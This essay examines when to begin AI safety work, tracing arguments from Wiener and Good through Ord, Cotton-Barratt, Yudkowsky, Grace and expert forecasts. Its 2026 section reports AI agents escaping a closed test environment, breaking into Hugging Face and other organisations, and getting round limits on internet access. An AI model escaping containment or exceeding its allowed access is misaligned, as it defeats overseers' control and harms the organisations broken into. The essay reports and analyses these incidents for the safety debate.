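# When to Start Discussing AI Safety: The Case for Beginning Early and the Risk of Beginning Too Late

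## The argument about timing and where it came from

AI safety is the field that works to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm through accidents, misuse or a loss of human control. Much of it concerns machines that nobody has built yet, usually called advanced AI, which would match or exceed skilled people at most intellectual work. Some writers prefer the terms artificial general intelligence (AGI) or human-level AI, and reserve "superintelligence" for machines far more capable than people. Since the mid-twentieth century, some scientists have argued that people should discuss such machines, study how to control them and agree on rules for them well before they are built. Others have replied that the effort is premature or unnecessary.

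The argument depends on how many years remain until advanced AI arrives (T) and how many years people need to find, test and adopt a safety solution once they start work (L). To be ready in time, they must start within T − L years. If advanced AI is 30 years away and the work takes 10, they can wait 20 years. If AI is 8 years away and the work still takes 10, they are already two years late. Nobody knows T or L, and L may itself depend on the starting date, because researchers who wait may have better tools and real systems to test. A sceptic about timing can dispute either number or both. The first famous exchange on the subject was with a sceptic who doubted the danger itself, an objection that doesn't depend on either number.

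### Wiener and Samuel

The worry is older than the exchange. The English writer Samuel Butler predicted in the 1860s that machines would rule over people, and *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes Alan Turing, who in 1951 described the "new danger" of machines that think better than their makers. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), turned the worry into an argument about time. He presented it in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959 and published it in *Science* on 6 May 1960 as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*.

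Wiener argued against the belief that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change course. His counterexample was a checkers program that learned from its games. The simplest game programs of the day scored each possible move using fixed weights for factors such as the number of pieces and their mobility. Between games, the learning program reviewed the record of past play and looked for the weights that best fit the games that had been won. After 10 to 20 hours of this, Wiener reported, it could beat its programmer, who had chosen the factors but no longer controlled the strategy.

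Wiener then turned to the speed of machines. A machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so, and criticism then comes too late to be useful. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he cannot sense where his limbs are. An off switch does not help such an operator, since "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He also gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that people's understanding of their machines must keep pace with the machines' performance. He thought that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, they should make sure beforehand that the purpose they give it is the one they want.

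These delays last seconds or months in a machine already at work, and better instruments might in principle shorten them. Near the end of the article, Wiener turned to the development of science, a much slower process in which fifty years are like a day in one person's life. An individual scientist sees only a small part of it and has to judge the rest by imagination. Wiener rejected the assumption that the faster people put new powers to use, the better. This last page comes closest to the modern case for starting early, though he gave no date for the danger and proposed no programme of work.

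Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the best-known checkers program, replied to Wiener in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* includes his main claim, that "a machine is not a genie". He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. Two years later, in *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) took the same position, calling AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". On this view, if a machine can only carry out its programmer's intentions, there is no special problem to prepare for at any date, beyond the ordinary work of removing faults.

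Samuel's answer is weak on the intentions that merely "follow", because a programmer can write down every rule and still fail to foresee what the rules lead to, as Wiener argued about checkers. Later technology has widened this gap between writing the rules and foreseeing their results, so Wiener's description of the machines has aged better than Samuel's. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern neural networks, noted that engineers now design how a system learns, not what it does, and that the result is opaque even to them.

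Wiener's warning did poorly as a forecast for a long time. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, looked back on Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession" with automation and found the fears largely unjustified. Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past alarms over technology, considers the prophecy a failure, like Butler's. Two decades without a disaster are evidence that the danger was not urgent in 1960, but they are weaker evidence against the danger itself, because Wiener gave no date for it.

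The same notes by Samuel also show how badly an expert could underestimate the machines. In a 1952 paper, Wiener saw no great harm in computers, partly because he expected them to stay severely limited. He thought they would be unable to store and process information, which became their main uses. Yet in 1949, according to Pessimists Archive, he had drafted an article for *The New York Times*, never printed, which ended by warning readers that they could be humble and live well with machines "or we can be arrogant and die". Wiener, one of the best-informed people of his time, thus moved from alarm to calm and back within about a decade.

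### From Good to the open letter of 2015

I. J. Good, a British mathematician, gave a reason to think that the time for preparation could run out suddenly. Good (1962) had already imagined educating a machine, teaching it how it was built and asking it to design a larger and cheaper one. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) gives a fuller version of the argument. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. People would never have to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

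That proviso matters for timing because people may get no second attempt if the explosion is fast, so the first machine has to be docile from the start. Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he did not conclude that anyone should slow down. His reasoning gives no date, and it assumes that each round of improvement makes the next one feasible without requiring ever more time or equipment.

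For decades, most of the warnings came from outside the AI profession. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, set up a panel to examine them, which he co-chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, Oren Etzioni and Tom Dietterich. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, a site chosen partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to deal with the risks of recombinant DNA. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) does not press the comparison, pointing out that the biologists had faced a rush of new results and a recent moratorium on research, whereas AI scientists openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing.

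The panel was sceptical of an intelligence explosion and of any large-scale loss of control, but it still wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems. It also accepted the case for starting early on a narrower danger, malicious software that uses AI, and favoured work against it "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts".

In his slides for a January 2015 meeting, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman summed up the panel's view as careful study but "no high urgency for immediate action". Five years later, he said, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, chiefly because machine perception had begun to work after half a century of trying. The advance came from neural networks, whose core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Many researchers had moved on to other methods,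 and the field had not predicted the breakthrough. The panel may still have been right about the intelligence explosion, but its judgement of how fast the field was moving was out of date.

By 2014 the subject had reached a wide public. That year the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how machines might surpass people and how people might keep control. Brundage (2015), reviewing it for the journal *Futures*, judged it clearer and more rigorous than earlier books on the subject. In May 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* for the British newspaper *The Independent*. They wrote that if a superior alien civilisation announced it would arrive in a few decades, nobody would simply tell it to call on landing,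 yet the world was treating AI in more or less that way, with little serious research outside a few non-profit institutes. Opponents dispute the comparison's assumptions that AI's arrival has a rough date and that there is something useful to do in the meantime.

Selman spoke in January 2015 at a conference in Puerto Rico run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded the year before. The institute's report, *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), lists founders of the AI company DeepMind, senior Google staff, economists, lawyers and long-standing advocates of AI safety among the participants. The organisers excluded journalists and allowed nobody to share another person's remarks without permission. An open letter followed within a week of the closing session. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge announced it on 11 January in *Open Letter for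 Robust AI Research* (2015), with the support of over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers. More than 8,000 people eventually signed. Elon Musk gave $10 million for a research programme, according to the Future of Life Institute's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015).

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) drew broad support partly because of its wording. It recommends research that people can pursue "today" and proposes no limits on anyone's work. Yann LeCun, later a prominent critic of warnings about AI catastrophe, could therefore sign it alongside Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most insistent people giving those warnings.

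### Three claims in one

"Start early" can mean that public discussion, technical research, or norm-setting should start early. Each claim needs different support. Early discussion has to do more good than harm. Early research has to produce results that still apply to the machines that eventually appear. Early norms are worth having only if rules and habits take a long time to establish or are hard to change later.

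The AAAI panel wanted early research but not early public alarm. The public outreach that Horvitz and Selman reported was meant to explain how unlikely the radical outcomes were and to direct attention to nearer problems. The panel's interest in verification was not support for a public campaign.

The opposite split appeared in 2015 among readers of the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander's *No Time Like The Present For AI Safety Work* (2015) sets out the case in five steps:

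1. Unless humanity destroys itself first, it will eventually create human-level AI.
2. Progress will then continue to AI far above the human level.
3. Such AI will in time be so powerful that human existence depends on its goals fitting ours.
4. Useful research on that problem is possible now.
5. Since it is possible now, people should probably begin, because waiting for a clear and present need is unwise.

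Alexander gave each of the first three steps a probability above 95%, but gave each of the last two, which concern timing, only around 50%. His commenters mostly accepted the danger and were happy to argue about it in public, but saw no point in working on it yet. They argued by analogy that if Turing had tried to solve computer hacking in 1945, he might have advised people to lock their punch cards in a box where German spies could not read them. A reader on the forum LessWrong found a gap earlier in the argument, since someone can accept that human-level AI will come "eventually" but give it less than a 1% chance before the year 3000, and so have little reason to hurry.

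In his talk, Selman favoured early research on provable constraints and on separate modules that monitor a running system, but his view of early norms was mixed. He hoped for agreement on built-in safeguards but was doubtful about limits on what people may develop. He thought that AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but that restricting the underlying technologies would be much harder, since face recognition already existed and driverless cars needed autonomy. The case for early rules need not depend on early research being useful. Bengio answers those who would put off regulation until AGI takes shape by observing that laws, regulatory bodies and treaties take many years, if not decades, to put in place. That would be true even if no technical question could be answered until AGI existed, although Bengio wants early research as well.

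People give the same three replies to each of the claims for an early start. The first is that it is too early, because nobody can do useful work on machines whose design is unknown. The second is that researchers, companies and governments have already taken up the subject and need no further urging. The third is that it is too late, because discussion can no longer slow the race between frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time.

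In September 2026, OpenAI (in "Research acceleration") and Anthropic (in a post on measuring the pace of AI development) both said that AI systems already do part of their AI research under human direction. This falls well short of the intelligence explosion Good described, and both companies relied on their own measurements. But it means advanced AI may now be a few years away or less, though some forecasters still expect decades.

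## How much warning there will be

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars", according to Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*. He said overpopulation there might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, once people had settled the planet. In the same interview he pointed out that machines and people learn very differently. Translation programs had been trained on nearly every text that existed in both English and Chinese, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people did. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported that he repeated the Mars comparison at a conference the next year, while allowing that robots might some day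 be intelligent enough to worry about.

Stuart Russell, one of the four scientists who wrote the 2014 article about alien visitors, answered Ng in October 2019. His article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* argued that even a distant problem can call for immediate work, because solving it may take years. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, he wrote, the world would start an emergency project at once rather than wait until 2068, because nobody could say beforehand how long the work would take. TIME's *Stuart Russell* recounts that his book *Human Compatible* retold the alien story as an email, to which humanity sends an automatic out-of-office reply.

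Russell thought Ng's comparison with Mars was wrong. It sounds sensible partly because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments already put huge resources into making AI more capable. Russell compared this with a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

Russell's asteroid is a loaded example too. Like the alien visit, it has a known arrival date, and everyone agrees that it would be a disaster. People dispute both points about AI. Ng's claim was about the arrival date. If advanced AI is centuries away, there is plenty of time to wait even if the safety work takes 50 years, and Russell's reasoning would support Ng's conclusion. Still, by the same reasoning, the common argument that AI is decades away doesn't justify waiting unless the speaker can also say roughly how long the work will take.

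### An invented example

This example uses made-up numbers to show how the arrival date and the lead time interact. Suppose advanced AI arrives in 5, 15 or 30 years and the lead time is 5, 10 or 20 years. Each value is equally likely and the arrival date is independent of the lead time, so there are nine equally likely cases. Work that finishes on the day of arrival counts as in time.

People who start now are too late in three of the nine cases. This happens if AI arrives in 5 years and the work takes 10 or 20, or if AI arrives in 15 years and the work takes 20. People who wait ten years are too late in five cases. If AI arrives in 5 years, they won't have started, so they are too late however long the work takes. If it arrives in 15 years, they have 5 years to work, which is enough only for the shortest job.

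However, waiting may also shorten the work. If it halves the lead time, people are too late in four cases. Waiting does as well as starting now only if it cuts the lead time to a quarter, so that the 20-year job takes 5 years. Even then, all three failures are in cases where AI arrives soonest and nobody has done any work.

A more careful sceptic would start when a sign appears that advanced AI is near, rather than after a fixed ten years. Suppose a reliable sign appears a set number of years before advanced AI arrives, and people start now if the sign is already due. The table adds this plan to the others.

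| When the work starts | Cases out of nine that finish too late |
|---|---|
| Now | 3 |
| In ten years, lead time unchanged | 5 |
| In ten years, lead time halved | 4 |
| In ten years, lead time cut to a quarter | 3 |
| At a sign 20 years before arrival | 3 |
| At a sign 10 years before arrival | 4 |
| At a sign 5 years before arrival | 6 |

Waiting for a sign doesn't reduce the chance of finishing the work in time if the sign comes 20 years ahead, and reduces it only modestly if the sign comes 10 years ahead. If the sign comes only 5 years ahead, waiting for it gives a lower chance than waiting ten years and then starting without a sign. The example counts only whether the work finishes in time and ignores the money and careers that early work uses up, which models of effort over time try to include. But it shows how much the sceptic's plan depends on getting a clear sign early.

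### Whether there will be a fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a 2017 essay that no such sign will come. He began with fire alarms. Most are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. Yet people who would hesitate over the smoke will leave the building when the alarm rings. Yudkowsky thought this was because the alarm creates common knowledge. Everyone knows that it is time to go, and knows that everyone else knows it too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

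The idea rests on an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. A textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, describes the set-up. Participants filled in a questionnaire in a small room, either alone or with two other people. After a few minutes the experimenters let white smoke in through a wall vent and watched as it thickened. Of the participants who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors told to ignore it. In another version all three people were real participants, and in five of the eight groups nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough.

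That last result is striking because a group has more chances to react. If three people each had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke and acted independently, at least one would report it about 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). In the experiment, someone reported it in three of the eight groups, or 38%.

Yudkowsky put this down mainly to embarrassment. Each person hides any worry while glancing at the others, who are hiding theirs, and everyone concludes that nothing is wrong. Grace (2021) points out that Latané and Darley leaned towards a slightly different explanation, that people may fail to see smoke as dangerous when those around them are relaxed. The difference matters for AI because better evidence would help people who have misread the signs more than it would help people who already suspect the truth and are afraid of looking silly.

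Later studies limit how far the result applies. *The unresponsive bystander* (2005) compared emergencies with low and high potential danger. When the danger was low, people helped a victim more often if they were alone, but when it was high, the presence of another bystander made little difference. *Bystander Effect*, citing research by Richard Philpot and colleagues on security-camera footage of public conflicts, concludes that a victim is more likely to get help from somebody when more people are watching. In these cases the trouble was obvious. The evidence about AI is more like smoke of uncertain origin, which favours Yudkowsky's view, but a few minutes in a room with two strangers is still a limited model of a public argument that has lasted decades.

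The rest of Yudkowsky's essay is about experts and doesn't depend on the smoke experiment. He says they tend to judge how far away an invention is by how hard it looks with their present tools. In 1901, two years before they flew, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% sure that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran the first one. If leading researchers can be so wrong, people further from the work have little chance of seeing a breakthrough coming. Yudkowsky also described a conference panel whose well-known members agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive feat they were confident AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers.

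He therefore expected experts to be about as unsure shortly before AGI as they were in 2017, and some to still be saying that current systems were stupid and hard to work with. He thought anyone who proposed waiting should be able to produce a schedule showing which work would start when, and that without one they were just putting the work off.

### Rutherford, Szilard and the trouble with examples

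Nuclear physics provides the favourite historical example of a leading expert dismissing a technology just before someone saw how it could work. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in *The Times*. Soon afterwards, within a day in most retellings, he thought of a way to do it. If an atom that absorbed one neutron released two, those could set off two more atoms, then four, and the reaction would sustain itself.

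Rutherford's case alone proves little, and people remember it because the expert was wrong. To learn how often confident denials fail, we would also have to count the ones that turned out to be right, which are less memorable. Experts have also erred in the other direction. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. On its own, his mistake would suggest the opposite lesson from Rutherford's.

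The nuclear case also involved more warning than the short version suggests. When Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he did not know of any element that would sustain one. Chemists in Berlin split uranium at the end of 1938, Fermi's reactor ran in December 1942, and the first atomic bombs exploded in 1945. Szilard had nine years between the idea and the reactor, and nearly twelve before the bomb. Most other people had no warning, because the decisive work was secret. The case supports the claim that warning can be very unevenly spread better than the claim that nobody gets any.

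### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, agreed that fear of embarrassment makes people less cautious, but doubted that fire alarms solve this problem, even in fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the participant surrounded by actors stayed in the room even though an alarm rang. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do. Ten people died in a fire at a Woolworths shop in 1979, all in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals.

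Grace thinks people usually escape danger more gradually. Somebody asks whether anyone else can smell something, another person agrees, a third gets up to look, and the group's concern grows as the evidence comes in. In two of her examples from public life, no single event persuaded everybody at once. Some scientists were already worried about the ozone layer and investigating it when the US National Academy of Sciences found strong evidence of damage in 1976, and bans on the chemicals responsible followed. Concern about recombinant DNA began with a few people, and other scientists opposed them until the end.

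In *Beyond fire alarms*, the LessWrong discussion of Grace's essay, a commenter objected that this process often fails. If people reliably dealt with risks before they arrived, the commenter argued, it would be hard to explain why the COVID-19 pandemic became so bad, or how the *Challenger* and Chernobyl disasters happened. Grace had not claimed that the process was reliable, and she admitted that it looked rather unhealthy. She disagrees with Yudkowsky largely about how quickly concern builds. If concern takes 15 years to build and the solution takes another 5, that is soon enough if AI is 30 years away but too late if it is 10 years away.

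She also pointed out, as his essay had not, that people build fire alarms and decide in advance that everyone must leave when one rings. They write that rule long before any fire, so they do not look frightened for writing it. Institutions could do the same for AI by agreeing beforehand on a measurable result that will oblige them to act. Such an alarm would be no better at detecting danger than the people who set it, but they would not have to argue about whether to act once it went off.

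### Etzioni's canaries

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, proposed natural warning signs instead. His 2020 article, which *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"* reprints with objections, opens by asking whether people could wake up one morning to find that a super-powerful AI had emerged. He thought not, because certain "canaries" would collapse first, like the birds that coal miners once used to detect bad air. *New article from Oren Etzioni* lists them:

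- programs that can formulate learning problems for themselves
- fully self-driving cars
- AI doctors
- success at limited versions of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation.

Etzioni expected that once a canary collapsed, there would be ample time to design dependable off switches and decide what AI must never do. Critics questioned the word "ample". He had given reasons to expect a warning, but he did not estimate how long the safety work would take, and a warning is useful only if it leaves enough time for that work. If there is a real chance that the time after the first canary collapses would be too short, that is a reason to start before it does. The forum summary adds in his favour that people could hardly deploy driverless cars and AI doctors widely without first solving smaller versions of the safety problem, but it leaves open whether those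 solutions would work for AGI.

The canaries, or milestones meant to give early warning, have also arrived in the wrong order. Etzioni thought that by the time a machine passed the full Turing test, it would be too late for a warning. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, reported that judges in five-minute text conversations took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Driverless taxis still ran only in mapped areas of certain cities. Etzioni may have had a harder test in mind than a five-minute chat. But people can say that about any milestone once a machine reaches it. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, many concluded that chess required less intelligence than they had supposed. Researchers have since suggested choosing canaries by asking experts to map which milestones depend on which others. This might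 get the order right, though people would still have to agree on what reaching each milestone meant.

### How expert dates have moved

Without a clear sign, people have to rely on forecasts. AI Impacts has asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences several times when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In the first survey, of 352 researchers in 2016, the combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by around 2060. The 2022 survey gave the same date. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports that in the 2023 survey, of 2,778 researchers, the date moved 13 years closer, to 2047. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

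These dates are less reliable than they look. In every survey, the researchers asked some respondents a slightly different question, which was when machines could fully take over every occupation. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can presumably do every job, so the answers ought to be close. In 2016 they were 77 years apart, and in 2023 the 50% date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Such large differences between similar questions suggest that respondents don't have firm views about the timing.

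More recent forecasts haven't settled the matter. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 and published the results in "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines". The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among people with strong forecasting records. The institute set a demanding standard for AGI, requiring it to outdo nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so its dates are not directly comparable with those of AI Impacts. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

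The median is the wrong figure for deciding when to start. In the invented example, people who start now fail only if AI arrives in less than 30 years. In the 2023 survey, the researchers' median forecast for machines outdoing people at every task was 2047, but they gave a 10% chance of it happening by 2027. If that forecast was right and a safety solution would take ten years, there was a 10% chance that the solution would come about six years too late, even if work started immediately.

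### The case for a slow arrival

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that "arrival" is the right way to think about AI. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world deeply but over decades. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. Methods can improve quickly while adoption stays slow, because firms have to reorganise their work, retrain staff, and satisfy regulators and customers. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they had rebuilt their factories around them, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous.

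If they are right, there will be plenty of warning. Problems would appear in limited uses first, and people could correct them before use expanded further. There would be no single deadline for a complete solution, so there would be little point in subtracting the lead time from an arrival date. Their account of adoption has historical support, and it is a strong answer to anyone who predicts an economic revolution directly from an AI's test score.

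But some dangers can arise before AI is widely adopted. A developer runs its most capable models on its own computers for months before customers can use them, and a model could escape control during that time. Developers can also adopt AI for their own research much faster than a hospital or a bank could, since they need little outside permission. The slow view is therefore more convincing about jobs and the economy than about a loss of control during development.

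### The alarms of 2026

That objection became less hypothetical in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests, Anadolu Agency reported. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations that September, former US Treasury official Connor Martin describes how a once abstract debate then entered the mainstream. He gives the Hugging Face break-in as one cause. He also mentions an Anthropic report on users who had tried to get its model Claude to help with research that could aid in building biological weapons, and the cumulative effect of more scientists giving warnings and more people seeing for themselves what AI could do.

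Developers also paused some of their training. OpenAI reported in "Path to Astra" (September 2026) that it stopped part of its training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in "Improving our alignment and security efforts" (August 2026) that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September an agent in another OpenAI training run got around limits on its internet access. OpenAI then said it would pause training and other work with tools on its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI needed this second pause within weeks of ending the first, which counts against the idea that one scare is enough to fix the problems.

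Opinion also moved quickly, at least at the top of the industry. In mid-September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in an essay for slower improvement of the best models, and within 24 hours leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with him. Yudkowsky's essay had predicted that prestigious heads of AI laboratories would still be publishing articles against fears about AI when AGI was almost complete. For these four companies, that prediction now looks wrong. Grace's account fits the events better, because concern rose in steps, and some people risked looking foolish before others joined them. Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, then publicly echoed him.

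But agreement went no further. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry did not need a general slowdown, ETV Bharat reported, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety. President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. Martin compares Anthropic and OpenAI's position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. Both were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, though OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said that safety concerns would delay his company's sale. Shares in AI companies fell that week. An alarm might have helped the students in the smoke-filled room, who feared only embarrassment, but it would not have helped people who stood to lose a fortune by leaving first.

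A "warning shot" is a harmful but survivable event that shows people a larger danger is real. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that such events are likely to be ambiguous, because people will seldom all see an AI weak enough to be stopped as a threat. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, people might conclude only that they need better AI for defence. The page adds that shocks do not by themselves produce sensible policy. COVID-19 did not lead governments to ban the riskiest research on viruses, even though nobody could rule out a laboratory accident as its cause.

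By August 2025, according to the same page, people had met the existing signs of trouble with indifference. The response a year later was clearly stronger, but the page's main point, that a warning shot helps only people who have prepared for it, holds up reasonably well. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that already studied loss of control, were able to publish an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in within weeks, while governments and companies had no agreed plan for slowing down.

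The narrow form of Yudkowsky's claim has held up so far. No event has made experts and officials agree on how many years away advanced AI is or what they should do about it. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave its median date of 2050 shortly before the break-ins, and it is unclear whether its members have since changed their minds. The broader claim, that until the very end people would stay about as unsure and inactive as they were in 2017, has held up poorly.

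Whether the alarm came early enough depends on when advanced AI arrives, which nobody knows. If it arrives in 2050, the alarm in the summer of 2026 came 24 years ahead, which is longer than any lead time in the invented example. If it arrives in 2031, a solution that takes ten years had to be under way by 2021. Most of the people who called for restraint in September 2026 had not yet done so by then.

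## What early work is worth compared with late work

An early start helps only if the early work is still useful when advanced AI arrives. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord asked when an hour of work on existential risks (threats to human survival or to humanity's long-term prospects) does the most good. He found one general reason to work late and four to work early, so the best time depended on the kind of work.

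### Ord's five factors

The reason to work late is what Ord called nearsightedness. The further away a risk is, the harder it is to see how likely it is, what form it will take and what would help. He imagined someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe. She might learn afterwards that AI wasn't the most serious risk, that she should have worked on policy, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved her problem anyway. This wouldn't be her fault, but she would have achieved more by waiting until she knew more.

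Some work is worth more when people do it early. Ord's first example was course setting, which is checking whether a field is heading in the wrong direction and correcting it if so. This is easier before people have built up skills and funds for the wrong purpose. He also included self-improvement, such as education, better organisation and political influence, as long as the gains last and need little upkeep. Another example was growth, which is using work now to get more work later. Money invested at a few per cent a year might pay for twice as much labour in two or three decades. Ord thought an hour of early recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of work later, until the movement ran out of people who were easy to interest. He warned that growing too fast could change a movement's values or make it collapse.

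Ord's last factor was serial depth, the number of steps that people have to take one after another. Even a large crew can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before finishing the ninth. If safety research has many steps like this, extra people and money at the end can't make up for a late start. Serial depth is the only factor on Ord's list that directly favours early technical research rather than preparation for it, and the one he was least sure about. The examples he knew from business covered a couple of years at most.

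Ord concluded that people should focus more on building the field and choosing its direction over the next decade, and leave more of the research on particular risks to later decades. He thought such research in 2014 might well be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on the field's growth or direction might be worth ten times as much. He gave no calculation for either figure.

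Ord also allowed some exceptions. Early research might show whether a risk was credible, win the respect of academics, or sustain a movement that would otherwise have nothing concrete to offer. These exceptions are broad. A new field can hardly recruit researchers without research to show them, so his advice allows for more early research than his figure of a tenth suggests.

### When nobody knows the date

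Ord's advice relied on having decades to prepare. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), by Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, considers what changes if AI might come much sooner. It compares work that would help if human-level AI arrived within 20 years with work that would help if it arrived in 20 to 70 years. Almost everyone thought the later period more likely, but only people already working on the problem could prepare for an early arrival, while many more would have a chance to prepare for a late one.

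His model assumes that nobody knows even roughly how hard the safety problem is. Suppose it could take anything from 10 to 10,000 researcher-years, and each tenfold range is equally likely to contain the true figure. Increasing the total work from 10 to 100 researcher-years then gives a one-in-three chance of solving the problem. Going from 100 to 1,000 adds the same chance but takes ten times as much extra work.

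In other words, the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total effort, x. The slope of a logarithm is proportional to 1/x, so the value of an extra unit of effort is too. An extra year of research is worth ten times as much on a problem that will get 100 years of work in all as on one that will get 1,000.

Cotton-Barratt then valued an extra unit of present work on each case. He multiplied the probability of the case (p) by the relevance of present work to it (n), and divided by the total effort it would receive before the solution was due (r). Dividing the early case by the late case gives a product of three ratios:

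value(early) / value(late) = (p_early / p_late) × (n_early / n_late) × (r_late / r_early)

He asked researchers at the institute for estimates. Their median answers were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival as to late arrival, and that the late case would receive 10 times as much effort in total. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so by these estimates work aimed at early arrival was worth about three times as much as work aimed at late arrival.

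In that model, present work has no effect on how much work other people do later. In Cotton-Barratt's second model, at the opposite extreme, work attracts more work, and the total on each problem grows exponentially until people need the answer. If someone raises the total so far by 1%, it stays 1% higher than it would have been. With logarithmic returns, an extra 1% is worth the same however large the total is, so the arrival date doesn't affect the value of the work. Apart from probability, that value depends only on how much work it takes to add 1%, and therefore on how much people have already done. The median estimate was that the late problem had received three times as much past work as the early one. This gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the late case was worth about 1.5 times as much as work on the early case.

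The answer therefore depends on whether work done today brings in more work later. Cotton-Barratt thought both models were unrealistic and that the truth was probably somewhere between them. He also warned that the results depended heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns. If an extra unit of effort were worth 1/√x instead of 1/x, the tenfold difference in total effort would change its value by a factor of only about 3.2, and the first model would give a tie.

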